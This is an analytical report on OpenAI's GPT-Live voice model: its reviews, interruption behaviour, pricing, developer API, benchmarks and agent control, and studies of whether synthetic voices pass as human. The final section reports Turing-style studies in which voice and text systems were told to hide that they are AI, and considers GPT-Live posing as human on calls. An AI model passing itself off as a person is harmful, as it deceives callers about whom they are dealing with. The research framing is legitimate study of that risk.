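The people who tried GPT-Live agreed that it interrupted less. Engadget's reviewer wrote that it no longer cuts users off mid-sentence, and that they can speak before it finishes. ZDNET found that it waited through pauses more naturally than the older modes did.

"No longer" is probably too strong. Suppose a reviewer pauses to think 40 times and GPT-Live never cuts in. If it wrongly interrupted 7% of pauses, the chance of such a clean run would still be:

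0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 5%

A few good conversations can't rule out an error rate of several percent, which a daily user would soon notice. OpenAI still warned of interruptions in November. The reviewers' impressions are good evidence that GPT-Live improves on Advanced Voice Mode, especially since Agora's measurements also suggest this, but they aren't good evidence that the interruptions have stopped.

The most common complaint in the early commentary was that the model interrupted users by responding too often. *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* (roughly, "OpenAI's new voice model has annoyed users first"), published by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 about nine hours after the launch, describes online opinion as polarised. Some people saw great potential, particularly if they could use the model for programming, while many others found its frequent responses irritating. According to the article's subtitle,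 a voice assistant has to learn when to be quiet as well as how to talk.

That and The Verge's headline can both be right, though they seem to conflict. GPT-Live starts fewer full answers while the user is still talking, but it also says "mhmm" and "yeah" during the user's turn, which Advanced Voice Mode didn't do. People who hated being cut off will notice the first change, but those used to a silent listener may notice the second more.

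The commentary relies on screenshots of individual posts, so it can't show how widespread the irritation was. GPT-Live was still rolling out to users that day, and some of the people complaining may have heard it only in OpenAI's demonstrations. A backchannel may be more irritating to someone watching a video than to the person speaking, because the viewer doesn't need a sign that anyone is listening. However, users may tire of the sounds only after a week, and none of the reviewers reported on that.

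### Whether the answers were useful

Willison, who had largely stopped using the old voice mode because its answers were weak, called the new model "very impressive". He talked with it for an hour, which suggests it held his interest. He doesn't compare its spoken answers with typed ones, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two remained.

Engadget's reviewer found that the Instant level easily handled most everyday questions. Switching to Medium or High added "a split second or two" of thinking but didn't spoil the flow of conversation. According to the article, people using the mini version could not choose a level.

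Engadget's estimate that High takes two seconds longer per answer than Instant is probably about right for ordinary questions but too low for hard ones. In OpenAI's telephone support test, High took 160 seconds longer per task, which would mean 80 answers per task if each took an extra two seconds. More likely, the support tasks involved longer reasoning, or High continued working on problems after Instant had stopped.

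These accounts provide little evidence on accuracy. Reviewers can tell immediately when the voice interrupts them, but they have to look up its claims to check them, which is hard to do while out walking. Engadget and The Deep View both say the model can still make things up, but neither reports checking a set of spoken answers. OpenAI's test scores therefore remain the better evidence, even though OpenAI chose the tests.

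### Manner of speaking, and loyalty to the old voice

Willison's one complaint was that GPT-Live had interrupted him with laughter when he wasn't joking. ZDNET's reviewer thought the voice and timing had improved but still found the assistant noticeably polished. A smooth, friendly delivery suits a recipe but can be tiring in a conversation about a problem at work.

Some users wanted a voice with less personality. *Voice mode y live* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, complains about "the current ChatGPT Voice/Live experience" and prefers Standard Voice Mode. It dates from 17 May, seven weeks before the launch, so it can't be about GPT-Live. But it clearly explains what some people valued in the old chain of three models, and therefore would want from any replacement.

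The writer used Standard Voice Mode to think aloud. It let them type or speak in one chat and hear replies with the same reasoning, memory, tone and personality as the written ones. They said the newer voice felt like "a separate layer inserted into the conversation", and that moving from a serious written chat to speech could make the assistant less accurate.

GPT-Live addresses part of this complaint, since it uses memory and passes hard questions to the models behind text chat. But unlike in Standard Voice Mode, the text model doesn't write the exact words the user hears, so a carefully worded answer may come out shorter and chattier.

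Users also cannot fully correct this in the settings. OpenAI wrote in November that ChatGPT's preset personalities did not apply to GPT-Live. Users can ask for a different tone or pace only within an individual conversation, so someone who wants plain answers without cheerfulness may have to say so at the start of every call.

### Languages and accents

Engadget's reviewer called GPT-Live a great tool for live translation because it responds so quickly, but didn't name the languages. A quick translation can still be wrong, and a user who needs an interpreter usually can't tell.

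The Deep View reported that GPT-Live translated a presenter's speech into Hindi during the demonstration, and its writer considered this a standout feature. The old voice mode made an unnatural "thinking" sound while it processed speech, which forced the speaker to stop.

The Deep View calls the demonstration's Hindi translation simultaneous, but also says that GPT-Live "chimed in with the completed Hindi translation". The Next Web reported that the model spoke while the presenter was still talking. If GPT-Live waited for a complete passage, as a turn-based model does, the demonstration was less of an advance. It may have done both, speaking over the presenter at times and catching up in the pauses. The Deep View doesn't report what a Hindi speaker thought of the translation.

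OpenAI had warned at launch that GPT-Live might have a foreign accent in some languages. By mid-November, the company offered two additional voices each for Brazilian Portuguese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. This suggests that the nine original voices, which have to serve every language, did not sound native enough in all of them. The new voices may fix the accent without fixing hesitant or unidiomatic phrasing. Native speakers would have to rate both sets of voices to find out, and reviews in English are no substitute for those ratings.

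### Missing features

Engadget's reviewer regretted the lack of video and screen sharing, and told readers how to switch back to the older model in the settings. This worked in August, but users lost GPT-Live's timing while the camera was on.

In *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, Hall (2026) called the lack of plugins for email, calendars and the workplace chat service Slack "a big disconnect" for Voice users. Speech is most useful when people's hands are busy and they can't open those apps themselves.

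### The missing comparison with rivals

Like The Batch, 钛媒体 objected in a commentary that OpenAI had compared GPT-Live only with its own older model. It named Moshi, PersonaPlex and Gemini Live as earlier work in the same direction, and described GPT-Live as a way for ChatGPT to catch up. It also said OpenAI tends to design new tests around its latest model's strengths.

How much this matters depends on how well a rival would have done against Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-Live-1's 75.7% in the preference test is equivalent to odds of about 3.1 to 1. A common statistical model for such contests (Bradley–Terry) assumes that odds can be divided to compare two systems that have both faced the same opponent. OpenAI didn't test Gemini Live, so its results in this table are invented:

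| Gemini Live preferred to Advanced Voice Mode | Odds for Gemini Live | Odds for GPT-Live-1 over Gemini Live | GPT-Live-1 preferred to Gemini Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.1 / 1.5 ≈ 2.1 | 68% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.1 / 2.3 ≈ 1.3 | 57% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 3.1 / 4.0 ≈ 0.8 | 44% |

All three rows are consistent with what OpenAI published. GPT-Live could be clearly better than Gemini Live or somewhat worse.

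OpenAI may have compared GPT-Live only with the previous version because most people who opened ChatGPT Voice in July wanted to know whether it had improved. But comparing it with rivals would not have been difficult. Raters could have held the same conversations with Gemini Live. OpenAI could also have measured timing directly with Full-Duplex-Bench, which Nvidia had already used to test PersonaPlex and a version of Gemini.

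The commentary also points out, correctly, that the gains in science and web search don't prove that the voice model itself is much better.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI dealt with missing features more visibly than with complaints about manner. These are its responses up to mid-November:

| Complaint or gap | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- |
| Laughter at remarks that weren't jokes | Apparently adjusted after Willison reported it |
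| No file uploads or Projects | Added on 7 August |
| No plugins for email, calendars or Slack | Added on 23 September |
| Remaining interruptions | Advice to use headphones, a quieter room or the iPhone's Voice Isolation setting |
| Frequent "mhmm" and "yeah" | No separate setting, but users can ask for a different style |
| Preset personalities don't apply | Unchanged |
| No video or screen sharing | Promised at launch, still missing |

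Some entries are not reactions to users. OpenAI had promised video and screen sharing before users could complain, and had probably planned plugins too. It took 11 weeks to add plugins, a long wait for people who wanted to ask about their next meeting.

OpenAI also made changes that suggest problems reviewers hadn't mentioned. A voice conversation can continue while the phone is locked or the user is in another app, so it's easy to leave one running by accident. Since 7 August, when such a conversation no longer seems active, the mobile app can ask whether the user is still there and end the session if nobody answers. The same update made conversations start faster on Android.

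On 9 September, OpenAI moved Go subscribers from GPT-Live-1 to the mini version, with up to three hours of use a day. OpenAI's raters had scored the mini version noticeably lower for flow and pleasantness. Favourable reviews from July and August were probably based on GPT-Live-1, a stronger model than the one Go subscribers now had.

### Whether people talked to ChatGPT more

There is no good public evidence on this. OpenAI's figure of 150 million people a week dates from the launch and includes Dictation, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure since. Even a higher total would be inconclusive, because ChatGPT's audience could have grown for other reasons and many people try a new feature only once.

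A useful measurement would compare how many minutes people who had ChatGPT before July spent in spoken conversation before the launch and two or three months after it. It would exclude Dictation and account for each plan's limits. OpenAI could also compare users who received GPT-Live on the first day with similar users who received it a few days later, but this would show only the short-term effect.

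The Deep View's issue about the launch reports an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,000 British adults, in which a quarter of regular language model users said they turned to them for meaningful conversation. This suggests an audience for a better voice, but the survey covered language models in general, so it can't show what GPT-Live changed.

Willison had mostly stopped using voice but talked to GPT-Live for an hour, and Engadget's reviewer, who normally typed, enjoyed several long conversations with it. Both had a professional reason to try the model, though, and neither has reported whether they kept using voice.

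## From ChatGPT to desktops, apps and phone lines, July to December 2026

On 23 July 2026, fifteen days after the launch, OpenAI added GPT-Live to the ChatGPT desktop app. At launch the model could do little outside the conversation. OpenAI said desktop users could now use it to control their computer and coordinate their AI agents.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to start there. In April, Karpathy had said that voice was neglected partly because there was more money in coding, and programmers work in the desktop app. On 9 July, OpenAI had merged its programming product, Codex, into ChatGPT to form ChatGPT Work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, reports that Codex had five million weekly users at that point, and that its head soon afterwards said it had ten million users. The second figure may not be weekly, so use had not necessarily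 doubled.

### Directing several agents in one conversation

Users can start a desktop conversation with a button in the ChatGPT app, or with a keyboard shortcut while they are working in another program. OpenAI's example is a work trip. With some invented details, the session might go like this:

1. The user presses the shortcut and asks for three things: check the calendar for conflicts, search the inbox for changes to the flight, and prepare notes for the meetings.
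2. GPT-Live passes on the requests, agents start to work on them, and the user goes to make coffee.
3. The user calls out "Has my flight moved?" One agent has found an email from the airline, so GPT-Live gives the new time. The agent preparing the notes keeps working.
4. The flight now lands too late for the first meeting. The user asks for an email proposing eleven o'clock, and an agent drafts it.
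5. The user approves the email and ends the call before the notes are ready. They appear in the chat later.

OpenAI says that in the last step, a task can continue in text after the call ends in ChatGPT Work on the web and on phones. The desktop app presumably works the same way.

A turn-based model could also start three tasks. Full duplex helps more in the third step, when the user wants to ask about one task without waiting for the others, and whenever the user has nothing to say. But speech is an awkward way to manage many agents. A user can stop a task on a screen by clicking on it, whereas saying "stop that one" doesn't specify which task. If three agents finish together, the user has to listen to the results one after another.

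Programmers can use voice in the same way with Codex. For example, they can ask for a bug fix and then discuss the next feature while an agent works on the fix. In late October, OpenAI began rolling out another model for such work, GPT-6.1 Terra, in ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

### What the agents may do

Talking to ChatGPT doesn't give it any new permissions. If the user hasn't connected an email account, no agent can search the inbox. An employer's restrictions apply to both spoken and typed requests. OpenAI's help page states the rule about approving actions on the screen for the web and phones only, so the desktop app may handle approval differently.

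In Agora's noisy room, GPT-Live sometimes answered voices that weren't addressing it. In an open-plan office, it could pass a colleague's "just delete the old ones" to an agent as an instruction. On-screen approval would probably stop that, but it wouldn't stop a mistaken search or a question sent to the wrong agent, since those don't normally need approval.

The rule is less practical in a car. Drivers can start a ChatGPT voice conversation from the dashboard through Apple CarPlay, but OpenAI tells them not to touch the phone while the car is moving. They can therefore dictate an email but may have to park before sending it.

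OpenAI had promised in July to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools, and computer control arrived about two weeks later. Most of the new tools probably belong to the agents rather than the voice model. If so, the promise may not have applied, though it makes little difference to the user which of the two controls the computer.

The desktop release coincided with GPT-Live's arrival in workspaces that did not get it at launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise ও Edu* (2026), the Bengali version of its notes for large organisations and universities, lists two products under 23 July. One is for ordinary conversation, and the other, which started in the desktop app, is for ChatGPT Work and Codex. By the end of October, people could also use voice in ChatGPT Work on the web and on phones to make documents, presentations and spreadsheets or to operate a browser.

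### The model developers already had

Outside developers didn't get GPT-Live until September. In the meantime they were using GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI had released on 7 May and which was much better than Advanced Voice Mode. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2 for Live Voice AI and New Voice API Models* describes a single model that hears, reasons, uses tools and speaks. Developers could choose among five levels of reasoning. The model could also say "let me check that" before a lookup and run several lookups at once, as GPT-Live later did.

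OpenAI reported that GPT-Realtime-2 correctly answered 96.6% of the questions in Big Bench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning, up from 81.4% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. On Audio MultiChallenge, it scored 48.5%, up from 34.7% for the earlier model. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 also did well in outside rankings. It came first in Scale AI's ranking for Audio MultiChallenge and in the testing company Artificial Analysis's ranking for conversational dynamics, and tied for third in Artificial Analysis's version of Big Bench Audio.

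These results matter for judging GPT-Live because in September OpenAI compared it with GPT-Realtime-2.1, the next version of this model. GPT-Realtime-2.1 was a much stronger baseline than Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI had used for comparison in July.

### GPT-Live-1 for developers, 10 September

On 10 September, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 in its API, with support for telephone calls and a wider choice of voices. Developers choose the backend model. OpenAI suggests its model Luna for large numbers of simple tasks, such as scheduling, and GPT-6 Astra for complicated customer problems.

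The backend can also be an agent. In OpenAI's sample program, a developer asks a question aloud about a software project, Codex looks through the code, and GPT-Live speaks the answer. Codex can read the files but not change them, and its instructions are to reply in two short spoken sentences. Because its access is read-only, it is also instructed never to stop and ask for approval. Skipping approval would be reckless if Codex could change the files.

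Companies that don't want to build all this can buy OpenAI Presence, a service in which GPT-Live answers questions, takes approved actions in a company's systems and passes difficult cases to people.

OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*, lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 July 2025. That is 15 months later than the cutoff Willison got from the old voice mode, but more than 13 months before developers got access.

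OpenAI limits how many conversations a developer can run at once. The limit is 25 in the lowest paid tier and 500 in the highest, and developers in the free tier get no access. If calls last four minutes on average, 500 lines can handle up to:

500 × 60 / 4 = 7,500 calls per hour

That is plenty for a chain of restaurants but perhaps not for an airline on the morning of a snowstorm.

### The price of a ten-minute call

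The voice model costs $0.05 per minute, which OpenAI bills by the second:

10 minutes × $0.05 = $0.50

OpenAI charges separately for the backend model and any tools it uses, such as web search. The phone company's charges presumably come on top as well. To see how much the backend matters, suppose it receives five requests during the call, and for each one reads 8,000 tokens and writes 400. With an invented price of $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, the cost is:

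40,000 × $1 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $6 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.05

The whole call then costs about $0.55. With a backend ten times as expensive, the call costs $1.02, and the backend accounts for slightly more than half of that. So a developer who wants to save money should first check which requests need the expensive model.

GPT-Realtime-2 has no price per minute. It costs $32 per million tokens of sound it hears and $64 per million tokens it speaks, or $0.40 per million for earlier input that it reuses. Suppose that in a ten-minute call the caller and the model each talk for four minutes, that a second of the caller's speech takes 10 tokens, and that a second of the model's takes 20:

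Caller: 240 × 10 × $32 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.08

Model: 240 × 20 × $64 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.31

Rereading the conversation before each of 20 replies adds about 3 cents, bringing the total to a little over 40 cents. Under these assumptions, the two voice models cost roughly the same. However, GPT-Realtime-2 does its own reasoning, while developers using GPT-Live must also pay for the backend. GPT-Live also costs the same during silence, so if the caller spends eight of the ten minutes looking for a document, the developer still pays 50 cents.

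OpenAI sells a cheaper alternative to GPT-Live-1 for some jobs. GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates from more than 70 languages into speech in 13, costs $0.034 per minute. An hour of interpreting costs $2.04 with that model and $3 with GPT-Live-1.

### Full-Duplex-Bench and the 30-point gain

OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 beat GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench, the test that Nvidia had used for PersonaPlex. The test plays recordings to a model and checks how it reacts. The model should stay silent when the recorded speaker pauses mid-sentence to think, and answer promptly when the speaker finishes a question. In other recordings, it should say a brief "mm-hm", or stop talking because the speaker has interrupted.

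OpenAI also tested how the models react to four kinds of speech: a voice in the background, the user talking to somebody else, a backchannel such as "mm-hm", and a real interruption. The model should stop talking only for the real interruption. Another test measured how quickly the models started replying, and OpenAI reports large gains there too.

A gain of 30 points could take a model from 40% to 70% or from 65% to 95%, which would be very different products. In Thinking Machines' results from May, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 46.8 out of 100 on tests of interruptions, backchannels and other voices, which gives a rough idea of the starting point. If GPT-Realtime-2.1 did about as well and OpenAI's test was similar, GPT-Live-1 would have reached about 77, close to TML-Interaction-Small's 77.8. That would be a big improvement, with a good deal left to fix. But GPT-Realtime-2.1 may have scored higher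 than GPT-Realtime-2, and OpenAI may have combined the situations differently.

An overall score also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. A model that never spoke would still pass every test that requires waiting through a pause, even though it would never answer a finished question. Gemini had tended toward silence in Nvidia's tests. A language tutor and a taxi company would want different balances between waiting and answering quickly, so developers need the scores for each situation more than the total.

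Still, this is better evidence about timing than OpenAI's preference test from July, because both models hear the same recordings. But recordings don't react. A real caller who gets interrupted may stop, start again or hang up, and the test doesn't measure how well the conversation recovers.

### Customer service tasks

OpenAI also reports that GPT-Live-1 ranked first on τ³, the simulated customer service test, with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort as its backend. In July, OpenAI had published only telecom results for GPT-Live. The September result gives equal weight to airline, retail and telecom tasks.

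A first place means that GPT-Live did better than other companies' systems, which the July comparisons didn't show, but the voice model may not be the reason. Most of the July gain in telecom came from a stronger backend, and Astra was among OpenAI's strongest models in September. A developer who pairs GPT-Live with a cheap model would probably get a lower score.

A separate banking test has 97 tasks, in which the system has to look up the bank's rules and use account tools. With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error for a system that solves half of them is:

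1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 97) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

A lead of a few points over a rival in banking could therefore easily be luck.

OpenAI used a different backend, Terra at low effort, for requests that contain hesitations and corrections, such as "Book me in for Tuesday, no, sorry, Wednesday." One score measures whether the system makes the right tool calls, in this case a booking for Wednesday only. Another measures whether the spoken answer matches what the person wanted. A system can pass the first and fail the second if the backend books Wednesday but the voice confirms Tuesday.

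### What the first customers reported

OpenAI's announcement quotes several customers, all of them favourable. The only timing result with a number is Speak's, a cut of almost 80% in interruptions. OpenAI adds that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think before the tutor responded. This suggests that the improvement came partly from waiting longer, which suits a beginner searching for a verb but would be less welcome on a call to a bank.

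Tony Stoyanov, whose company handles conversations with medical patients, said that replacing its chain of models with GPT-Live-1 removed 23,000 lines of code, or 80% of the code base. That figure doesn't measure whether patients get the right appointment. Much of the removed code presumably coordinated the separate models and dealt with interruptions. The company now has less to maintain but depends more on OpenAI when something goes wrong.

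Yelp, which uses GPT-Live-1 to take reservations and food orders by phone, reported "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" without giving the rates. Its chief technology officer, Alex Levy, also said that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences. If so, better timing may be leading people to drop the clipped style they use with phone menus. Yelp could test this by counting the words in callers' sentences before and after the switch to GPT-Live-1.

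OpenAI chose these customers, so companies with disappointing results were unlikely to appear. Their figures may also reflect changes other than the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-Realtime-2, the property company Zillow reported that its success rate on its hardest test calls rose from 69% to 95%, but only after it also improved its instructions to the model.

### Whether GPT-Live hears names and numbers correctly

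A caller can't type an order number into an ordinary phone call, so mishearing matters more there than in the ChatGPT app. The best outside evidence on this comes from Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service and had early access to GPT-Live-1. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* (Brückner, 2026) compares GPT-Live-1 with speech recognition from Deepgram and Microsoft Azure on telephone-quality audio. Parloa tested about 20,000 samples each in English and German, and about 3,000 each in Spanish, French and Japanese.

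With ordinary sentences, GPT-Live-1 did nearly as well as the specialised systems. Its share of wrong words was within about three percentage points of theirs in English and German, and within 3.5 points of the best one's in the other languages. Numbers and codes were harder in some languages:

| Language | Numbers | Codes of letters and numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1–2 points behind | between the two specialised systems |
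| German | 1–2 points behind | 9–21 points behind |
| Spanish | similar to English and German | 11–18 points behind the best |
| French, Japanese | 11–12 points behind the best | 11–18 points behind the best |

Codes are difficult because one wrong character spoils the whole code. If a system gets 98% of characters right, and its errors are independent, it gets a six-character code right only 89% of the time:

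0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89

GPT-Live-1 also made mistakes when it repeated codes it had heard correctly. In Brückner's example, a caller gives the booking reference AB7K42. The system records it correctly, but the voice reads back "AB7K4", so the caller tries to correct a record that was already right. In some tests, simpler instructions lowered read-back accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points.

When Parloa repeated parts of its test with the same recordings and settings, the overall scores hardly changed, but about 20% of the items went from right to wrong or the reverse. If accuracy was 80% both times, for example, about half of the items that were wrong in the first run were right in the second. Asking a caller to repeat a code should therefore often help. The specialised systems were more consistent, so a company that handles many booking references may want to run one alongside GPT-Live.

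Parloa ran its main test on a preview version of GPT-Live-1, then repeated the English and German parts on a newer version and found no material change. Five weeks after the developer launch, however, OpenAI released a successor to GPT-Live-1 that, according to 凤凰网, recognises letters and numbers more reliably. The German and Japanese results in particular need repeating with that model.

### GPT-Live-1.1 and Quip

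OpenAI began rolling out that successor, GPT-Live-1.1, in ChatGPT on 15 October, and 凤凰网 reports that developers can use it too. A smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, arrived the same day and replaced GPT-Live-1 mini. OpenAI promised that the update would make accents more natural across languages. The company also added voices, including an English one called Bubbie.

At the end of October, these were the models and allowances for voice in ordinary chats:

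| Plan | Model | Allowance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | Quip | limited, amount not published |
| Go | Quip | 3 hours |
| Plus, K-12 Teachers | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |
| Pro, $100 a month | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours |
| Pro, $200 a month | GPT-Live-1.1 | unlimited unless abused |
| Business Standard | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours, then 1.25 credits per minute |
| Business Premium | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours, then 1.25 credits per minute |
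| Older Enterprise and Edu plans | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |

Newer Enterprise and Edu contracts charge for every minute instead. The allowance of hours applies to a rolling 24-hour period, so a Plus subscriber who talks from eight to eleven in the evening doesn't get a new allowance at midnight and has to wait until the following evening.

Voice in ChatGPT Work uses the same allowance, and the tasks it starts also count towards the user's Work limit. Three agents preparing a trip can therefore use much more of a subscription than the two-minute conversation that started them. The desktop app has separate limits.

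The backend has probably changed again since October. MacRumors' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-Live to Make ChatGPT Voice Feel Like a Real Conversation* carries a notice, dated 23 November, that OpenAI was bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to text chat for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. Voice shares its model controls with text chat, so that model may now answer paying users' harder spoken questions, though OpenAI hasn't announced this for Voice.

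GPT-Live still lacked video and screen sharing in mid-November. ChatGPT Voice will lose both features when OpenAI retires Advanced Voice Mode on 11 December, unless OpenAI adds them to GPT-Live first.

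## Whether people can tell the voice from a human one, and why it matters

Research on synthetic voices has to separate three questions: whether a voice sounds human, whether it would fool someone in a live conversation, and whether people who know it is an AI still respond to it as a person. The answers can differ, since a voice that sounds human in a recording may become unconvincing as soon as someone talks to it, and people may say "please" and "thank you" to a voice they know is a machine's.

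### From "Her" to GPT-Live

On 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice, its chief executive Sam Altman posted one word, "her". In the 2013 film *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Many people thought that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded like Johansson, who said she had turned down an offer from Altman to voice ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice, but it withdrew the voice.

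That dispute was about one person's likeness, and nobody thought Johansson herself was answering. Other critics disliked the breathy delivery and giggling, which sounded to them like flirting. A week after the demonstration, Scharth (2024) warned in *ChatGPT is now better than ever at faking human emotion and behaviour* that users might form deep attachments to such a voice, which could lead to over-reliance and manipulation.

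Later that year Altman said voice mode was the first AI to trick him into thinking it was a person. "I was so convinced, like, Argh, it might be a real person," he said, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode tricked him*. He knew he was talking to an AI but said the voice had affected "some circuit" in his brain, so his remark is better evidence of an automatic social response than of a mistaken belief.

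When GPT-Live came out, Altman, who was promoting it, called it both magical and real, according to a headline on 凤凰网. AInauten's summary of ZDNET's independent test describes the assistant as almost human but "recognizably synthetic". Early critics mostly complained that it responded too often or laughed at the wrong moment, not that they had mistaken it for a person.

Some people find a near-human machine eerie, an effect known as the uncanny valley. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of chatbot personality, cites earlier research that found this effect weaker with voice and text systems. It may be stronger with robots and animated figures, whose appearance can also seem slightly wrong.

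### Whether the voice sounds human

The simplest test is to play people a sentence and ask whether a human or an AI produced it. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did this, each with 50 British listeners. The researchers used 40 recordings of real people and two kinds of synthetic voice, generic voices and clones, from the company ElevenLabs. They made the generic voices by specifying only a gender, an age group and an accent, and the clones by giving the software about four minutes of recordings from each real speaker.

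This is how often listeners labelled each kind of voice "human":

| Voices in the experiment | Real people | Generic AI voices | Voice clones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real and generic | 81% | 41% | – |
| Real and cloned | 62% | – | 58% |
| All three | 72% | 39% | 70% |

Listeners could hardly tell the cloned voices from real people's. They did better with the generic voices but still mistook about four in ten for human.

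The recordings in the column for real people were the same each time, yet listeners answered "human" 81% of the time when the other voices were generic and only 62% when they were clones. Listeners apparently began to doubt real people once the fakes were good. In any such test, a result like "passed as human 58% of the time" therefore means little unless we also know how often real people passed.

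The test also made it somewhat easier for the synthetic voices to pass as human. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and avoided recordings with hesitations, so listeners had fewer signs of a human speaker. The human speakers were also reading aloud, which makes people sound less natural than they do in conversation.

Synthetic voices did much worse when compared with improvised speech. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer service staff with the same words spoken by six commercial text-to-speech systems. Listeners heard the customer, then the actor's version and a synthetic one in varying order, all over a simulated phone line. They said the synthetic voice sounded more like a real person 19% of the time.

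A separate group was asked which agent they would rather talk to, and they chose the synthetic voice 36% of the time. The most popular system, from the company Cartesia, was chosen 49% of the time, about as often as the actors. So people can like a voice that doesn't sound fully human, and a company that wants satisfied callers may gain little by making its voice harder to recognise as synthetic.

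OpenAI's entry, gpt-4o-mini-tts, ranked last on both questions, but it is an older text-to-speech model that reads finished text aloud. GPT-Live hears the caller and can adapt its tone, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-Live would rank. Listeners also notice differences more easily when they compare two versions side by side, whereas a real caller hears only one.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam-call clips to 22 people, who classified only 37.5% correctly. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so something probably misled them. Most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI. The study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, and the two people may have sounded stiff reading a scammer's script.

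None of these tests included GPT-Live. OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the nine remastered voices, so it isn't clear whether they are closer to the cloned voices or the generic ones in Lavan and colleagues' study.

### Whether it would fool someone in conversation

A conversation gives a listener much more evidence than a sentence does. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe in *Human or Machine?* as the first Turing test for systems that both hear and speak. In a Turing test, people try to tell a machine from a human by its conversation. The researchers recorded 28 volunteers talking to nine voice systems in a studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and added conversations between people. In an online game, 397 players then listened to the recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was human.

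The table shows how often players took selected speakers for human:

| Speaker | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| Spark-TTS, reading a script | 25.6% | 36.6% |

No system came close to the 50% that Li and colleagues required for a pass, even though the researchers gave many systems a human role, told them not to reveal their identity, and discarded conversations in which they did.

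A second group of raters scored the recordings on 18 features to find out what was wrong. The systems were close to human level in logic and in remembering what had been said. But their rhythm was too regular, they rarely said "um" or audibly took a breath, and the emotion in their voices was unconvincing. They also gave too much praise. For example, one might call a five-day trip to Korea "absolutely amazing". Text-to-speech software reading a natural script did at least as well as most of the systems, so word choice seems to matter as well as sound.

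GPT-Live would probably do better than GPT-4o did, since it has newer voices and can respond while someone is talking. But this test could hardly have shown the second improvement, which is what distinguishes a full-duplex model. Li and colleagues left out many human conversations with interruptions and evened out the pauses in all the recordings, to stop network delays from revealing which speakers were machines. That was fair to the systems they tested.

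A well-timed "mhmm" might convince a caller that GPT-Live is human, but in Agora's tests it was much slower than a person to reply and to stop when interrupted. A caller might take these delays as a sign of a machine or blame them on a bad connection.

The players also only overheard the conversations. Someone talking to the machine can ask it awkward questions, which should make detection easier. Live tests of this kind exist for text, and a model can already pass as human in them if someone sets it up to do so. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges in live chats took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular persona, and much less often when it wasn't.

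There seems to be no published test of whether people can tell GPT-Live from a human. The closest work, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, tested other voice models by having GPT-Live-1 play a human user who often says "mhmm" and interrupts mid-sentence. GPT-Live-1 evidently played the part well enough to be useful for this testing, but no listener had to decide whether it was a person.

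GPT-Live could plausibly fool many people in a short call if a developer told it to play a human, given the results for voice clones and for text. The risk may be higher than the tests suggest, because participants knew that some of the voices were fake, while people answering the phone usually aren't listening for signs of a machine.

### Whether people respond to it as a person anyway

Users of ChatGPT Voice know they are talking to an AI, so for them deception matters less than attachment. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally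 expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

At the end, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", which means compulsive use that does harm. These are the main results for voice. A minus sign means a better outcome than with text, after accounting for people's starting scores and time spent:

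| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average use per day | 4.35 min | 5.56 min | 6.16 min |
| Loneliness (scale of 1–4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
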